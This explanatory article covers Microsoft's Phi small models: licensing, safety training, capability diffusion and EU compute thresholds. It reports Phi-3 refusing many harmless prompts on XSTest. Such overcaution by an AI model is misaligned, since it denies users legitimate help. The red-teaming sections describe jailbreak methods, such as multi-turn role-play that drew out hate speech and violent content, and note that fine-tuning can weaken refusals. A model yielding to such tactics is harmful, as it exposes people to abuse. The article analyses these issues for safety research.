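AI Business' *Microsoft Launches Phi-2* reported in December 2023 that anyone could download phi-2 from Azure or Hugging Face, but that its Microsoft Research licence ruled out commercial use. Microsoft switched the model to the MIT licence within a month. The file history on Hugging Face shows that Microsoft uploaded the new licence on 5 January 2024, and the programmer Willison (2024) noted the change the next day in *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT*.

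Microsoft released Phi-3 under the MIT licence from the start. The licence, one of the most permissive in common use, lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Unlike Meta's licences for its Llama models, it has no list of forbidden uses.

In its model card for phi-2, Microsoft says it wanted to give researchers "a non-restricted small model" for work on safety problems such as reducing toxicity, understanding social biases and making models easier to control. Microsoft Research's announcement also recommended phi-2 for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Because phi-2 had no safety training, researchers can test how well a method reduces toxicity without having to separate its effects from those of the developer's own safety training. The model is also small enough for a university group to run many experiments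 on a single graphics card. The original licence already allowed this kind of research, so the change to MIT mainly let companies build products on phi-2.

### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft intended Phi-3 for products, so it trained the models to refuse harmful requests. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a five-stage "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft repeated several times.

1. The training team collects safety data. Some comes from public data sets, which the team improved partly by having GPT-4 write new answers, and some is Microsoft's own.
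2. The team trains the model on this data, mixed with ordinary post-training data. The model first learns from example answers, then from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.
3. Automated tests check the candidate models for safety, and also for any loss of general quality. The team picks the best candidates.
4. A separate red team, whose job is to find flaws by attacking the model, tries to get harmful responses from those candidates.
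5. The team works out from the tests and the attacks where the model is still weak, and this decides what data to collect for the next round.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. One had little skill and asked directly for harmful material, either once or over a whole conversation. The other disguised requests, used tricks already circulating online or gradually led the model towards a harmful topic. GPT-4 played the attacker in some of the conversations, and people checked the automated scoring. The team tested Phi-3 only in English.

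After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft points out that the underlying rates of harmful responses are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team wrote the prompts to cause failures. The red team's findings had also shaped the training data, so the models may have improved less on unfamiliar attacks.

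Phi-3.5-MoE still had safety problems when fluent speakers tried to elicit harmful content in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known tricks in all four languages, though it often refused in English even when the request was in another language. But role-playing over several turns got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four. Microsoft did not test less widely used languages extensively, and it acknowledges that safety training in English may carry over to them less well.

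The clearest evidence of what safety training adds comes from Phi-3.5-Vision, the version that reads images, because Microsoft scored the same model with and without that training. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is safer, the training raised the model's score on all three tests, but by very different amounts: from 4.7 to 9.1 on one public test, from 3.6 to 5.4 on another, and from 7.1 to 8.2 on Microsoft's private one. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, the finished model still sometimes deciphered captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

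The red team attacked Phi-3 only through prompts. People who download the weights can also fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals. Microsoft cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

### Refusing too little and too much

A model that refused everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. XSTest, a public benchmark, therefore has 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports these results.

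| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused 3 of the 200 unsafe prompts and Phi-3-mini refused 150, which shows how much post-training changed the models' behaviour. But Phi-3-mini also refused 58 of the 250 safe prompts. Refusals like these are a serious fault for someone using a model to summarise a history chapter or answer questions about medicines.

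Microsoft presents the results as a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. That is generally true, but the trade-off can be much smaller. Llama-3-8B refused more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini and only 6 safe ones. Microsoft writes that Llama-3-8B "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates Llama-3-8B's lead. Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama-3-8B and still answered more of the unsafe ones.

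Phi-3 compares better on Microsoft's internal tests, in which GPT-4 plays a hostile user over several turns. Attempts to make the model break its safety rules produced harmful output in 12.3% of cases for Phi-3-mini, 13.0% for Llama-3-8B and 15.0% for phi-2. More seriously harmful continuations of a text were rare for all three, at 0.7%, 1.3% and 2.9%. The gap between phi-2 and Phi-3-mini is surprisingly small, given how rarely phi-2 refuses. Some attacks on phi-2 may have failed because it follows instructions poorly and often drifts into irrelevant text.

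### Did curated data make phi-2 safer?

When Microsoft Research announced phi-2, it reported that the model was less toxic and biased than open models that had gone through safety training, and it attributed this to the careful choice of training data. Its evidence was a test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to toxic and harmless sentences about various groups of people.

This does not contradict phi-2's XSTest result, because the two tests measure different things. A model trained on little abusive text may seldom produce any unprompted but still comply when a user asks for it. Microsoft warns in the model card that phi-2 can produce harmful content "if explicitly prompted or instructed to do so".

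The internal tests offer some evidence that the training data reduced harmful output. Mistral 7B is a useful comparison because, like phi-2, it rarely refuses anything. Phi-2 reproduced protected third-party material in 24% of cases, compared with 56% for Mistral 7B, and gave harmful summaries in 14%, compared with 22%. The two models scored about the same on the other two tests of harmful output. Filtered training text could explain phi-2's lower rates, but so could its difficulty following instructions. Microsoft did not rely on data alone for Phi-3.

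### From Phi Silica to Aion Instruct

Microsoft built a small model called Phi Silica into Windows for its Copilot+ PCs, laptops with a chip designed for AI. Most people who have used a small Microsoft model on their own device therefore probably never downloaded one. Al-Joundi lists Phi Silica at 3.8 billion parameters, the same as Phi-3-mini, with an input limit of 3,500 tokens.

Microsoft (2025) next introduced Phi-4-mini in test versions of its Edge browser in May 2025, with an interface that lets websites send prompts to the model. Until then, a website could run a model on a visitor's computer only by delivering its own copy. Edge downloads the built-in model once, when a site first calls it, and then shares it among all sites, according to Microsoft's *Prompt API* documentation. The user's text can stay on the computer, and the developer doesn't pay for a cloud service.

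Phi-4-mini, though a small model, was too big for many computers. According to Faisal, it needed at least 5.5 GB of memory on the graphics card. In a post dated 2 June, the Edge team acknowledged that the hardware requirements had limited the model's availability and introduced a preview of Aion Instruct, which can also run on computers with no graphics card (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft planned to release Aion Instruct's weights in July but did so only on 19 November, again under the MIT licence, when it made Aion Instruct the standard model in Edge.

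Microsoft gave up some breadth of knowledge to reach more devices. Aion Instruct scores 55 on the MMLU exam questions, about the same as phi-2 and well below Phi-3-mini's 69. Microsoft said it did not train the model to excel at world knowledge, according to Local Model Watch. Aion Instruct scored 84 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, compared with 58 for the much larger Phi-3-medium in Microsoft's earlier tests. Following instructions matters more than recalling facts for tasks such as shortening an email or rewriting a paragraph that the user has supplied.

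In Windows, Aion Instruct will accept 32,000 tokens, about nine times as many as Phi Silica. Microsoft will pair it with a separate content-moderation model and has added an invisible watermark to the text to meet rules in some regions. Most apps will switch without work from their developers, but those with custom prompts or their own fine-tuned additions to Phi Silica will need changes.

Reports differ on when the switch begins. Al-Joundi announced that testers in the Windows Insider programme would start receiving the model in late November, while Faisal gave the start as December. On 26 November, *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), still described the change as a plan. Microsoft aims for general release in late January 2027.

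## What do capable small models mean for the spread of capabilities?

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the few developers who reach it first to many other people. When Microsoft puts a model on people's laptops and phones, it gives them abilities that only a few developers could offer a year or two earlier. Phi-3 shows three ways this happens: training a model to a given score gets cheaper, developers use large models to generate training data for small ones, and people run the finished model on hardware they already own.

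### Three routes

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. Training gets cheaper because better chips provide more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the developers with the most money can use the same improvements to reach higher performance than before. Unless performance hits a ceiling, the leaders therefore stay ahead while other developers reach the leaders' earlier level.

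Phi-3 also benefited from larger models, which filtered and wrote some of its training text. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* argues that scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with size and data, assume a fixed source of data, and that frontier models have undermined this assumption. Training a small model this way requires a stronger model to exist first, but the small model can still surpass its teacher on a narrow skill. Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues name as its teacher, scored 49%.

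Private use matters because most people will never train a model. Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that people can use only the models they train themselves, so an individual has to wait until training costs fall enough to afford it. Releasing the weights removes that wait. Adapting a released model can also take far less compute than training it. The Dutch version of phi-2 took about 2% of the compute Microsoft used for the original. Hosted models are getting cheaper too, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the provider of a hosted model can see prompts and close accounts, whereas people can run Phi-3-mini offline without anyone else seeing what it does.

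### How far behind the frontier?

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It worked out the largest model that would fit on the card at 4 bits per weight, about 40 billion parameters for the newest card. It then fitted one trend line to the best scores among models of that size and another to the best scores overall, and measured the average time between the two lines. The lag was about 7 months on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and 12 months in LMArena's user votes.

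Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Some of the scores it collected show how much the estimated lag depends on the benchmark.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31 | – | 1275 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 32 | 50 | – |
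| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47 | 70 | 1322 |
| Phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 33 | 54 | 1201 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60 | 74 | 1335 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 57.5 | 71 | 1258 |
| Hunyuan-4B | August 2025 | 61 | 52 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85 | 87 | 1461 |

Phi-3-medium caught up with GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond in ten months, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally capable, because neither scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. In the user votes, Phi-3-medium was still 74 points behind GPT-4.

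Most of the models Epoch AI studied are too big for a phone. The exception in the table is Hunyuan-4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, which is about the size of Phi-3-mini. It matched the GPQA Diamond score of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 11 months later. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scored only 52%, which the leading models had passed by February 2024, about a year and a half earlier.

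The evidence on phone-sized models in late 2026 is patchier. In April the investor Tunguz wrote that Gemma 4 E4B, a free Google model that runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval 23 months after GPT-4o came out. HumanEval tests only short Python problems, so this is weak evidence of general ability. He also calculated a 450-fold reduction in size, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's parameter count. Microsoft's Aion Instruct only matches phi-2 on MMLU, though it follows instructions far better than Phi-3 did.

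Discussions of open models often cite a shorter lag. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure covers models of any size, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, which are too large for any phone. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't see.

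### Capability per parameter

Researchers have also tried to measure how quickly small models improve for their size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's "capability density" as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

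Sun Maosong's team trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve showing how loss falls as model size and training text increase. A second curve, fitted partly to larger models, converts loss into benchmark scores. Working backwards through both curves converts any model's score into an effective size, and dividing that by its actual size gives its density. The team applied this method to 29 open models, including Phi models, on five benchmarks of exam questions, reasoning, maths and code. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. An updated version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

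A doubling every 3.5 months means the size needed for a given score falls about 11-fold in a year. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found a similar rate by a simpler method. Among more than 5,000 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, the size needed for one fixed average score fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in early 2025, so his figure does not cover the most recent models.

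Both results depend on public benchmarks, and Xiao and colleagues mostly used scores that developers had reported themselves. They acknowledge that contamination and tuning for benchmarks inflate some of these scores. Density is also a flawed measure of efficiency because the reference models' effective sizes assume training on one trillion tokens, while Llama-3 was trained on 15 trillion. A developer can therefore raise a model's density by training it for longer, as Microsoft did with Phi-3-mini. This reduces the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, but not the compute needed to train it.

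Density also doesn't distinguish skills from facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts, from well known to very obscure, that a model can't work out by reasoning. If the densing law held for facts, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. This result is better read as a limit on the law than as a falsification, as Li calls it, because Xiao and colleagues measured mostly other abilities. It fits Phi-3's weak recall of facts and suggests that reasoning skills spread to phones much faster than detailed knowledge.

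### Less compute for the same score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. They first put 179 models on a single scale, using 38 benchmarks that overlap enough to link them. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty. They then relate capability to training compute, F:

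C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three families of Llama models, chosen because models in the same family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

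The uncertainty is large. The first two Llama families give factors of 5 and 4, the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute for a distilled model's final training run doesn't include what its developer used upstream. Their sixfold estimate is therefore a poor measure of the gain from having GPT-4 write the textbooks.

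### Phi-3 and the European thresholds

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because for each token a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to adjust its weights. For phi-2, this gives 6 × 2.7 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. In the training time Microsoft reported, its chips could have performed at most about 3.6 × 10²² operations. The estimate therefore implies that they ran at 63% of their peak speed, which is high but achievable.

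Two thresholds for training compute are relevant under the European Union's AI Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This threshold is a guide, and a narrow model above it can fall outside the category. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The table compares the training compute of the Phi models, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, with both thresholds.

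| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Distance from 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | No | 440 times below |
| Phi-3-mini | 7.5 × 10²² | No | 130 times below |
| Phi-3-small | 2.0 × 10²³ | Yes | 50 times below |
| Phi-3-medium | 4.0 × 10²³ | Yes | 25 times below |
| Phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ | Yes | 12 times below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 2 times above |

Phi-3-medium therefore probably counts as a general-purpose model, but its open licence exempts Microsoft from some of the duties. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The summary would be informative for this series because Microsoft has kept its training data private. For models released before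 August 2025, the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply.

Epoch AI points out that compute rules typically count only the student's training run and ignore the teacher's. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The EU AI Act partly closes this gap. One of its recitals, which explain how to interpret the Act, says that the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

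Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data could move Phi-3-mini over the lower threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the generator uses, so a generator using 200 billion parameters per token would add the missing 2.5 × 10²² FLOP after about 60 billion tokens. Microsoft hasn't said how much synthetic text it made for Phi-3, but phi-1.5 had about 20 billion tokens and Phi-4 had 290 billion, so the total could plausibly be above or below 60 billion. Phi-3-mini would still be far below 10²⁵ FLOP. It would reach that level only if the count included GPT-4's own training, and then every small model that learned from GPT-4's output would count as a systemic risk.

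### Do compute thresholds miss small models?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds like these are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces, so a fixed number soon stops meaning what it meant when lawmakers chose it. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other figure. (The 10²⁶ line came from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.)

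Hooker's examples mostly compare parameter counts. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion. But thresholds are set in compute, and a small model with a long training run can use as much as a large one with a short run. Phi-3-medium is a better example because it used almost the same compute as BLOOM, which trained on about 366 billion tokens. That works out at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A compute threshold would treat the two models alike, though Phi-3-medium is far more capable.

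Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the rules are meant to identify the most advanced models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argues that the most advanced models have consistently used the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, a regulator can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

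Phi-3 fits this reply quite well. Its teacher was above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and Phi-3 did not outperform frontier models on any broad measure. A regulator that had examined GPT-4 carefully would have learned about most of what Phi-3 could do before Phi-3 existed. The reply is weaker for specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, some 750 times less than Phi-3-mini. They add that similar tools could help develop biological weapons.

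Finding a dangerous capability in a frontier model also helps only if someone acts before the capability spreads. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²³ in about two and a half years, and a released model can make it available on a gaming graphics card much sooner. Pilz and colleagues see this interval as time to prepare, when leading developers could share their findings with governments and use their stronger models for defence, for instance by fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in biology, where attack can be much easier than defence.

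Hooker is right that a compute threshold can't show who has a capability once it has spread, though it can still help identify which models to examine first, as its defenders argue. Lowering the threshold enough to include Phi-3-mini would also include many harmless models. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold with each year's models and combining it with several measures of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly defends thresholds as "one tool among many" and recommends using capability tests alongside them. The EU already allows some of this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds.

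Some harm has little to do with how capable a model is. Tech Policy Press gives the hypothetical example of a government using a small language model to screen asylum applications. A compute threshold would miss this use, but the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, including asylum decisions, apply regardless of a model's size.

### Access and misuse

The case for releasing small models is that far more people can use, study and change them. A clinic or law firm can keep confidential text on its own computers, and people with poor internet connections or little money can run a model offline without paying for each request. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to try a wider range of uses than companies do, because their interests are broader. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model without asking its developer for permission.

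The argument against releasing these models is that the developer permanently loses control of them. Puri notes that OpenAI has closed the accounts of people who used its models for cyberattacks, which makes an offline model more attractive to them.

It is much less clear how much harm this adds. Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He took past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, broke each into tasks such as writing posts or generating images, and measured the computing power needed to do those tasks with AI. Ten older Nvidia data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even his highest estimates. Ordinary business and research uses needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns, so restricting hardware tightly enough to stop the campaigns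 would also stop much legitimate work.

The simulation shows that a cheap computer could produce enough material, but it doesn't show that the material would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. The best evidence he cites for language models is a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. His evidence on phishing comes from Claude 3.5, a much stronger hosted model, and his evidence on deepfakes comes from specialised image generators. Reports of real attacks rarely name the model, so they can't show how often criminals use small language models or whether larger ones would have worked just as well.

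For biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, the added risk depends mainly on whether people can achieve more with a small model than with a search engine alone. Puri's simulations do not test this, and Microsoft's refusal tests for Phi-3 measure only whether the model answers, not whether its answers help. Li's results give some reason to expect that a small model working alone would help little, since dangerous work often depends on obscure facts that such models store poorly. However, a user who already has the right documents could supply those facts in the prompt, and small models are at their best when following and summarising supplied text.
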